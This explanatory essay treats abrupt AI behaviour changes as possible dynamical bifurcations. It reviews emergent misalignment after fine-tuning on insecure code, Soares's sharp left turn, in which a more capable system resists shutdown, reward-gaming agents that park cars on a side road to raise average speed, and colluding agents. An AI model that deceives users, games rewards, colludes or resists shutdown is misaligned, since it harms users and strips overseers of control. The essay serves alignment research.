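If B · (D − B) is positive, conversations that start on either side of the surface end in undesirable text, so the surface is not a basin boundary. Any desirable answers are only transient. The bifurcation in this model occurs where B · (D − B) passes through zero and desirable text stops sustaining itself. This requires the vectors B and D to change, which further training could cause. Fine-tuning can produce misaligned behaviour, but whether it does so by this route is a separate question.

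Short tests could easily miss such a change. In the numerical example, desirable text sustains itself if D = (0.99, 1). If D = (1.01, 1), the model switches after about 49 phrases, and if D = (1.001, 1), after about 499. A test of 20 phrases would show only desirable answers in all three cases.

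## Telling a bifurcation from other causes of abrupt change

Suppose a model passes a safety test at one checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights) and fails it at the next. A bifurcation is one possible cause. Alternatively, noise, a shock or a different starting point may have put the system in another basin while the old attractor still exists. Another possibility is that a single attractor moved smoothly but very fast within a narrow range of the parameter. Or the behaviour may have changed gradually, and the score jumped only because of how it is measured.

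Farid calls a spike in the training loss a bifurcation only when there is evidence that a parameter crossed a stability threshold. A jump alone isn't enough, because any of the four causes can produce one.

### A jump made by the score

Suppose a model writes an answer made of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, a 30-token answer is correct with probability p³⁰.

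| Accuracy per token | Success on 5 tokens | Success on 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 74% |

If training steadily raises p, the probability of getting each token right, the score on 30-token answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although nothing in the model changed abruptly. The apparent threshold also depends on answer length: the model gets half its answers right at p = 0.87 when they are 5 tokens long, and at p = 0.98 when they are 30. Changing the length is an easy way to test for this artifact.

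Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps in "emergent abilities" came from all-or-nothing scores and disappeared under continuous ones. However, 8% of the most abrupt tasks in a large test collection stayed abrupt, according to a figure from Schaeffer that Zhao, Qin and colleagues cite in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025).

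A system can bifurcate even when a continuous score changes smoothly, because its loss can change smoothly while an eigenvalue reaches zero. Although the abruptness of the jump from 4% to 74% is an artifact of the scoring, the jump is a real improvement for someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

### Two outcomes from the same training

Zhao and colleagues suspected that some jumps came from comparing single training runs. They trained small transformers to add long numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. They trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and another that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common accuracy jumped, but the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually.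 Someone who trained one model per size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds.

The clusters remained when the team replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token in an answer. They also appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The team randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing, and the distribution of question loss across runs had more than one peak (p < 0.001). When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every run scored around or above 25%.

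Another of their experiments comes closer to a choice between goals. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. On test sentences where the two disagree, a network that follows the grammatical rule scores 100% and one that follows the shortcut scores 0%. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% but some scored 0%, so networks trained on the same data had learned different rules.

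Two clusters of runs suggest that two basins coexist and the seed determines which one a run ends up in. But the clusters could also appear if every run makes the same switch at a different time. If the wait is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10,000 steps, about 37% of runs will not have switched after 10,000 steps. Longer training would distinguish the two explanations, because the lower cluster would empty only if every run eventually switches.

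The timing of an abrupt change can vary from one training run to the next. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia language models of five sizes, with ten seeds each. Abilities appeared sharply and at random points in training, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. Averaging such runs would hide the jumps, because if ten runs each jump from 0 to 1 at a different time, their average climbs in ten small steps.

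### What each test can separate

The table lists the expected result in the simplest case of each explanation. It covers only hard bifurcations, because soft ones start without a jump.

| Test | Hard bifurcation | Crossing between basins | Fast smooth change | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous metric | Still jumps | Still jumps | Steep slope | Gradual slope |
| Finer checkpoints | Jump keeps its size | Jump keeps its size | Jump breaks into small steps | Jump breaks into small steps |
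| Repeated seeds | Same threshold | Different times or outcomes | Same curve | Same curve |
| Reversing the parameter | Returns late or never | Usually stays in the new basin | Returns by the same path | Returns by the same path |
| Small push beforehand | Slow recovery | Ordinary recovery | Somewhat slow recovery | Ordinary recovery |
| Scaling near the threshold | Recovery rate falls to zero | Wait grows exponentially as noise weakens | Recovery rate levels off above zero | Threshold moves with the scoring rule |

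The rule dx/dt = h − 0.01x − x³, which has one stable target for every h, is an example of fast smooth change. Raising h from −0.001 to 0.001 moves the target from −0.068 to 0.068, which looks like a jump if the checkpoints lie at those two values. If h rises in twenty equal steps instead, no step moves the target by more than 0.01. The agent in the tilted two-well system, by contrast, drops by about 1.73 at its saddle-node however small the steps are. In a neural network, researchers can look between two neighbouring checkpoints by averaging their weights in different proportions and testing the resulting networks.

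Slow recovery alone cannot distinguish these two cases, because the recovery rate falls in both. In the smooth example it falls as h approaches zero but never goes below 0.01, whereas near a saddle-node it keeps falling towards zero. Varying the noise tests whether noise caused a crossing. In the two-well system, halving the noise made the average wait about 150 times longer.

To test for hysteresis in training, researchers have to keep the current weights, which are the state, change the training data back, and check whether the old behaviour returns. Loading an old checkpoint doesn't test this. If a model starts afresh with each prompt, the old checkpoint always restores the old behaviour, even if the old and current checkpoints lie on opposite sides of a saddle-node.

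### Grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump in what a network can do. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) summarises the main findings. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks memorised the training examples and, long afterwards, abruptly began to answer new ones correctly. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that internal circuits built from waves of particular frequencies emerged at the same time as this change. The scoring rule may make the jump look sharper, but it can't explain why the network computes the answer in a new way.

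If the data, the learning rate and the other settings stay fixed during a run, the training rule has not gone through a bifurcation, as with the pair of neurons that separated and specialised. The weights can still change abruptly. Let g be the strength of the general solution, and suppose that

dg/dt = g(1 − g)

Starting from one millionth, g takes 11.6 units of time to reach 0.1 and 4.4 more to reach 0.9. Plotted on a linear scale, this looks like a long plateau followed by a jump, but on a logarithmic scale g rises steadily throughout the plateau. The state is leaving an unstable equilibrium at zero.

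A small increase in g would help to test this account. In the toy model, raising g from one millionth to one thousandth brings the jump forward by 6.9 units. If memorisation were an attractor, the increase would decay and the wait would stay about the same. Comparing waits across repeated seeds would also help, because waits for a noise-driven escape from an attractor should be roughly exponentially distributed, whereas in the toy model a tenfold difference in the starting value of g changes the wait by only 2.3 units.

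Looking for the bifurcation in the trained network instead, with the weights as its parameters, is difficult because a transformer that answers in one pass has no long run in which to settle. Farid notes that the pass goes through a small, fixed number of layers, so "attractor" needs a finite-time definition there. The remaining explanation is a delayed passage from memorising weights to generalising ones. The circuit findings don't show whether the network needs noise to get over a barrier on the way.

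### A warning signal for training

Slower recovery might still give notice of such changes. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer propose a warning signal, the spectral heat capacity, that requires only the loss on a set of probe examples. They record these losses over a sliding window of training steps and compute a covariance matrix, which shows how the losses vary together. Its eigenvalues measure the size of each independent pattern of fluctuation, and the spectral heat capacity is the variance of those eigenvalues.

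If the losses on four probe examples fluctuate independently and equally, the eigenvalues might be 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the signal is zero. If they start to move together, the eigenvalues might become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The total fluctuation is the same, but the signal rises to 2.43. The participation ratio, a companion measure that estimates how many patterns of fluctuation matter, falls from 4 to about 1.2.

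The reasoning is that a new ability affects many examples at once, so their losses should begin to move together before the ability works. Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal on grokking, emergent misalignment and two other known transitions. An explanatory post, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, reports that the signal worked in essentially all of these settings without tuning. But tests on known transitions, like records of known collapses, don't show how often false alarms occur.

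A reader of the post asked whether gradual learning would also make one eigenvalue dominate. It can, because a steady trend adds variance here, as in other records. If the losses on ten examples each fall steadily by 0.3 within a window, the largest eigenvalue is 0.075 and the rest are zero, although nothing abrupt is happening. The method also cannot detect a change that leaves the losses on the probe examples unaffected, so the choice of examples matters.

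The theory covers what physicists call second-order transitions, in which the old minimum gradually flattens. According to the post, first-order transitions, in which a system moves between two separate minima once they are equally deep, give no such warning. This is true if noise moves the system at that point. With little noise, however, the ball in the tilted two-well system leaves its well only at the saddle-node, after its recovery has slowed, so an abrupt change can come with a warning.

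### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws that the prompts had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. Researchers disagree about the cause of this effect, which they call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three proposals: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, the model picks up the intent the data implies, or the training process itself favours broad change. These proposals address why the change is broad, but not whether it is abrupt.

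The usual scoring method could by itself make a gradual change look abrupt. A second model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Suppose the alignment scores have a standard deviation of 10. As their average falls steadily from 50 to 10, the share below 30 rises from 2% to 98%, with most of the rise occurring while the average falls from 40 to 20.

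In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) avoided the cut-off by comparing average scores. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and the open models also on secure code with two seeds each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a judge scored the results from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lower after insecure code than after secure code, by 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other. The cut-off therefore did not produce the broad misalignment in this model.

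Only two of the open models showed a significant gap with both seeds, and three more showed one with only one seed. These results don't show whether outcomes fall into two clusters. If 30% of runs became misaligned at random, two seeds would still agree 58% of the time.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints about five steps apart in runs of roughly 40 steps. In one DeepSeek run, the gap stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had learned 93% of the coding task, and then grew sharply. Across the affected runs, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. They conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long and that stopping early usually prevents it.

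The advice may be sound, but the evidence for a late and sudden onset is weaker. "Safe" here means that the gap was not statistically significant, and in one model even a final gap of 1.3 points was not significant. A gap could therefore have been growing for some time before it reached significance. Five steps are also an eighth of the run, which is too coarse to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The onset is not always late, either. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models tested became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 39% of the task.

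Other results suggest gradual change. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 analysis by Arnold and Lörch, in which alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default shrank the alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56 and kept 98% of task performance. The smaller steps may have moved the model less far along the same path, but a threshold further along that path would give the same result.

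Turner and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of a sharp transition. They reproduced the effect by training only a rank-one adapter, a small matrix added to the frozen weights, and reported a spike in the size of the gradient and a sudden turn in the adapter's direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They found a turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not line up with the misalignment scores and did not recur in later phases. The only clear gradient spike came at about the same step, and they call it spurious. A gradient peak can warn of a change in behaviour only if it reliably comes before the change, and in this model it did not.

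Rao and colleagues also ran the reversal test, training on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first the result looked like strong hysteresis, because about 40 safe examples removed the misalignment and more risky training failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the team had changed length as well as safety. After they matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. This removes the main evidence for hysteresis, but it doesn't show that the model changes at the same point in both directions.

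In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for coexisting basins by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that were better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss. This counts against an easily reached, well-behaved solution that fits the data equally well, though a wider search might find one. *Follow the Gradient* describes a 2026 argument that the broadly misaligned solution has a lower loss and is more stable than a narrow one. If so, training might move from the narrow solution to the broad one without crossing a barrier.

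In the models where the effect is strong, an artifact of the score may explain some of the suddenness, but it doesn't explain the broad change. A fast but smooth change is the simplest explanation for the remaining evidence. Nobody has shown a stability threshold, and comparing checkpoints doesn't measure recovery from a perturbation. Gradual learning can also produce Hennick and Corlouer's signal, so that signal doesn't settle the question.

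A better reversal test would mix risky and safe answers of equal length. Researchers would raise the risky share from 0 to 100% in small steps, let training settle at each step, and then lower it again, using many seeds. A smooth change would follow the same curve in both directions. Hysteresis would leave a gap between the two curves, but slow learning can too, so researchers would have to repeat the test, spending twice as long at each step. As the time per step increases, a gap caused by slow learning should keep shrinking towards zero, while one caused by coexisting attractors should level off.

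## Whether the sharp left turn is a bifurcation

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while its abilities stay about the same. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, considers what happens to a system's goals as its abilities grow. He predicts that some AI system will begin to generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will not generalise with its capabilities. He calls this the sharp left turn. Before it, simple training might make the system easy to direct and willing to let its operators shut it down. Afterwards, the system would plan and reason better than before but try to avoid shutdown.

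The hypothesis combines three claims: capabilities will spread to many domains, alignment methods that worked before will fail during the transition, and people will not manage to intervene in time. The transition need not be instantaneous, but it could be abrupt if many steadily improving skills were of little use until the system acquired a missing one. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later commentary, says readers often miss the part about specific dynamics that break alignment, and read the hypothesis as a remark that capabilities have generalised further so far. If the hypothesis is about dynamics, it makes sense to ask whether they amount to a bifurcation.

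### The argument from evolution

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more copies of their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to spread their genes. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms, which let people have sex without passing on their genes.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden rise in human abilities had a cause that AI development lacks. What other animals learn is lost when they die, whereas humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.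 AI developers already spend most of their computing power on learning, so they have no comparable unused capacity to draw on.

Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls part of this account of evolutionary history misleading. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that being able to explain a precedent's mechanism is not a reason to dismiss it, since that standard would rule out most historical comparisons. Pope's argument is stronger against a jump in capability than against a failure of alignment. He allows that progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He considers data gathering the riskier of the two because its feedback loops could carry a system away from human values.

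Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy but thinks a related danger remains. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they generate ideas, keep the good ones and build on them. An AI system that could do this in every field would keep creating options that its training never covered. Experiments and logic would correct its mistaken beliefs, but nothing comparable would correct its values.

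Byrnes also gives the opposing argument, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one, so a system that has learned human preferences could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes accepts this for systems that people supervise closely, but doubts that the preferences would survive repeated changes in the system's ideas and options.

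### A goal with nothing holding it in place

Anyone who calls the sharp left turn a bifurcation is committed to five premises:

- The system has an effective goal that is an attractor.
- Capability acts as a slowly changing parameter.
- At some level of capability, the intended target loses stability.
- What replaces it is coherent and unwanted.
- The loss is hard.

Soares's own description conflicts with the premise that the goal is an attractor. He compares good capabilities to an attractor well, because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. But this well has a free parameter, which is what the system optimises for, and he sees no comparable well that pulls the parameter towards what people want. In the simplest version, let u be the system's shortfall in competence and g its goal, with g = 0 the intended one:

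du/dt = −u

dg/dt = 0

After a disturbance, competence recovers but the goal g stays where it was pushed, so the attractor is the whole line u = 0. The zero eigenvalue along this line doesn't signal a bifurcation, just as it didn't along the two-weight network's curve of solutions, but here each point is a different goal. If growing capability puts even slight steady pressure on g, then g drifts away from zero without crossing any threshold.

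A defender of the bifurcation reading can reply that developers supply the missing pull through training and correction. If the pressure is r and the pull has strength k, the misalignment g follows dg/dt = r − kg and settles at r/k. With r = 0.1, g settles at 0.1 when k is 1 and at 1 when k is 0.1. The system then has an attractor, but it moves smoothly as k changes, as long as k stays positive. For the attractor to vanish or lose stability at a finite distance from the intended goal, the pressure has to grow with misalignment or the pull has to weaken with it. Soares does not say in his argument about the two wells that either happens.

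### Capability as a slow parameter

In a trained model, capability and goals both depend on the weights, so capability is strictly part of the state. We can treat it as a parameter only if the goal settles much faster than capability changes. This could be true when developers release a series of models and correct each one thoroughly before building the next. It would be false if capability jumped within a single training run, as Soares suggests it might. Byrnes expects a more gradual change, perhaps over a couple of years, which would make the condition easier to meet.

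However, the process that worries Byrnes gives another reason to doubt that the sharp left turn is a bifurcation. A system that discovers new options changes the conditions under which its goal has to hold, so the state affects the parameter. The state and the parameter then have to be treated as one larger system, which could change suddenly without any bifurcation, as in the toy model of grokking.

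### Does the intended goal lose stability?

Pope compares eight alignment techniques with eleven advances in capability and expects no catastrophic interference between any pair. For example, he expects that developers who know how to train a model on human feedback could still do so after changing the balance between model size and data. He expects some problems that ordinary engineering could fix, though he makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure. These expectations are mostly his judgement, but he proposes testing them by picking one technique of each kind and measuring whether the capability technique makes the alignment technique less effective.

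Byrnes, who was writing about the models of 2025, would answer that the sharp left turn has not happened yet, so results from models before it cannot settle what happens during it. Soares concedes that people who doubt his view now will probably still doubt it when it is too late.

If the sharp left turn is a bifurcation, this pessimism about evidence is partly misplaced, because critical slowing down should give a warning. Developers could push a series of increasingly capable models slightly towards bad behaviour and compare how much corrective training each one needs to recover. If the amount rose steadily with capability, that would support the bifurcation reading. If it stayed level, that would be evidence against a smooth local bifurcation nearby, but not against a collision farther from the target.

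Capability could also strengthen the attractor. A system that already has the intended goal has a reason to protect it, because a successor with different goals would not pursue it. The same reasoning applies to a system with the wrong goal, so it matters a great deal whether a system acquires the intended goal before it becomes able to protect its goals.

There does not seem to be a published model in which capability is the parameter and one system's goal is the state. The closest is probably Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, which studies whether humans and far more capable AI systems can both keep benefiting from each other. When AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, Mohseni finds that alignment lasts only while misaligned variants reliably suffer some loss, such as developers retiring them or customers leaving.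 A minimal version, simpler than Mohseni's, shows the loss of stability. If p is the share of misaligned variants, a their advantage and s the penalty they face, then

dp/dt = (a − s)p(1 − p)

With a = 0.3 and s = 0.4, a share of 1% shrinks by about a tenth per unit of time. If s falls to 0.2, the share grows at about that rate and eventually approaches 100%. The aligned population has lost its stability even though no individual system has changed its goal. In this version, restoring s also reverses the change, provided some aligned variants survive.

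*The enrichment paradox* (2026) does contain a bifurcation with two coexisting outcomes, but its state variable is human capability. As the control parameter rises, people who start autonomous keep nearly all their capability up to a transcritical bifurcation, then lose it sharply. People who start dependent have zero capability at every value of the parameter.

### What would replace the intended goal

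A bifurcation can replace a steady target with a cycle, chaos or an equally good target, so it takes a separate argument to show that the replacement would be a coherent and harmful goal. Soares argues that any capable system has an incentive to survive, whatever its goal, and that this incentive would overpower trained habits such as accepting shutdown.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) questions whether models pursue goals coherently. It splits a model's error into bias, the consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance, which is randomness in behaviour and outcome. If a model misses the intended result by 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 1, so variance makes up 10% of the total. Swapping the average miss and the standard deviation raises that share to 90%. The paper reports that models often fail in inconsistent ways, and that in an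 artificial environment variance came to make up most of the error as models grew.

If this holds for more capable systems, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a new goal. But high variance does not rule out a new goal. If a system's actions miss their target by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, the average of 100 independent actions will miss by about 1, give or take 0.3. A system that acts many times could therefore push the world consistently in the wrong direction even though each action looked erratic.

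Whether the result is unwanted depends on what the designer wanted. Byrnes imagines a designer who built humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes and returns today. The designer finds contraception and video games, but also that people still have children and have not died out. Byrnes thinks the designer would certainly be surprised, but that one could invent a designer who was pleased or horrified.

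### An illustration, and what it assumes

The following rule is an illustration and rests on no measurements. Let m be misalignment, with m = 0 the intended goal, c the pressure that comes with capability, and k the strength of correction:

dm/dt = (c − k)m + m² − m³

The table sets k = 1.

| c | Recovery rate at m = 0 | Basin boundary | Misaligned target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none | none |
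| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

When c reaches k, the intended goal loses stability and even the slightest misalignment grows until m is about 1. Lowering c to 0.9 then only reduces m to 0.89. m returns to zero only when c − k falls below −¼, where the misaligned attractor meets the basin boundary at m = ½ and both vanish.

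Most of this model's resemblance to a sharp left turn comes from the choice of terms. The jump and the hysteresis come from the plus sign in front of m², which assumes that misalignment reinforces itself. With a minus sign, the loss of stability is soft, and m is only about 0.01 when c is 1.01. The intended goal loses stability only because k stays fixed while c rises. If correction improved along with capability, so that k was always 1.1 times c, the intended goal would become more stable as capability grew. The rule also makes the replacement goal coherent by definition, because a single number m can only move to another resting value.

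The rule also assumes that training can remove all misalignment, so m = 0 is always an equilibrium. With a small constant source of 0.01 added to the right-hand side, the low-misalignment equilibrium instead disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation at c = 0.81, and m jumps from 0.11 to 0.77. With a source of 0.04, misalignment rises steeply but smoothly, with no jump at any c. So if correction is always a little imperfect, the jump could come earlier or not happen at all, depending on the size of the source.

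### A goal that was always different

The main alternative to the bifurcation reading is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a system that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, and when the researchers moved it, the system still tended to run to the end. Its effective goal had always been to reach the end of the level. Moving the coin did not change the system's dynamics, so its recovery rate would have given no warning. The report found little evidence at the time that goal misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems.

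This fits much of what Soares says, including his remark that the turn shows the earlier alignment was shallow. The system keeps pursuing its old goal, but becoming more capable lets it achieve that goal in ways people dislike.

Such a system can still change its behaviour abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine slightly wrong rewards. In four cases, behaviour shifted suddenly at a certain size and the true reward dropped sharply. In one, the agent controlled some of the cars where a side road joined a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the side road permanently. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 10 metres per second, or 8 if one car merges among them. Merging gives an average of 8, while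 stopping that car on the side road gives about 9.5, even though it never arrives.

Agents of every size had the same reward, so the larger ones were better at pursuing the same bad aim. In an aeroplane game, larger agents with a slightly wrong reward also scored higher on the true one, so the outcome was not always worse. Pan and colleagues call the sudden shifts phase transitions, but they compared separately trained networks, which doesn't show that any single agent's target lost stability.

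*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If designers limit the agent's capability enough, some proxy with much less information can still give better results than the present level. The result involves a threshold in capability, but the agent's goal is the same above and below it.

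Mohseni's payoffs give an even simpler case. An AI's output is proportional to the resources it keeps, but falls to a fraction θ of that if humans get less than they need to go on working. Suppose they need 20% of the resources. An AI that cared nothing for humans and could choose the split would get 0.8 by leaving them their share and θ by taking everything. It would leave them 20% while θ was below 0.8 and nothing once θ was above it. Someone who saw the humans' share drop to nothing might think the AI had stopped caring about them.

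### Drift, crossings and speed

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, claim that AI agents can go through a phase transition away from their training as they learn from experience after deployment. They trained a small language model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it rounds of easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. Its weights stayed fixed, but each new prompt included its past choices and rewards. After each round, they measured how often it used the tool on hard problems. For one version, the rate fell from 57.3% to 41.4%, 32.5%, 26.8%, 22.3% and 17.2%.

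This looks more like gradual drift than tipping, since the largest fall came first and most later ones were smaller. Han and colleagues place the most pronounced drop between the second and third rounds, but in their figures no version had its largest drop there. Using a tool less often is also a change of habit, which may not involve a different goal.

Their other experiment is better evidence of a threshold. Eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude. In one version, colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if at least four agents colluded and by 0.8 if fewer did, while the others kept what they had. Colluding therefore increases an agent's capital on average if it succeeds more than half the time. If every agent colludes with the same probability, that probability must be above about 36% for this to happen. If success requires two, six or eight colluders instead, it must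 be above 9%, 64% or 91%.

Alignment training cut the initial collusion rate in the four-colluder game from 76.8% to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another. Even the lower rate is only just at the calculated boundary, and collusion then increased. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged collusion. The calculation assumes that agents follow average rewards, which language models may not do. But it suggests that training moved the group's starting point without removing the basin of collusion, so a group could cross into it without any parameter changing.

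Capability might also rise faster than correction can follow, which would be rate-induced tipping. The table gives an observation that would favour each explanation.

| Explanation | Observation in its favour |
|---|---|
| Bifurcation | More capable versions recover ever more slowly from a small push, and repeated runs lose the goal at the same capability |
| Goal that was always different | A weaker, earlier version makes the same bad choice when someone hands it the new option |
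| Basin crossing | Equally capable copies keep different goals after different shocks or starting points |
| Rate-induced tipping | The same total rise in capability is harmless when developers spread it over more time |
| Gradual drift | Intermediate versions have intermediate goals and recover at an ordinary rate |

The most useful of these tests is probably to give a weaker system the new option, because this doesn't require a dangerous level of capability. In the traffic example, researchers could show a small network the strategy of blocking the side road and see whether it keeps using that strategy when trained on the same reward. If it does, the jump happened because the larger network discovered the strategy.

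Rising scores on capability tests cannot settle the question, however smooth or steep the trend, because they measure c but not k. A developer's decision to withhold a new model because it exceeded its authority in internal tests would not settle it either, because every explanation in the table allows a more capable model to behave worse than the one before.
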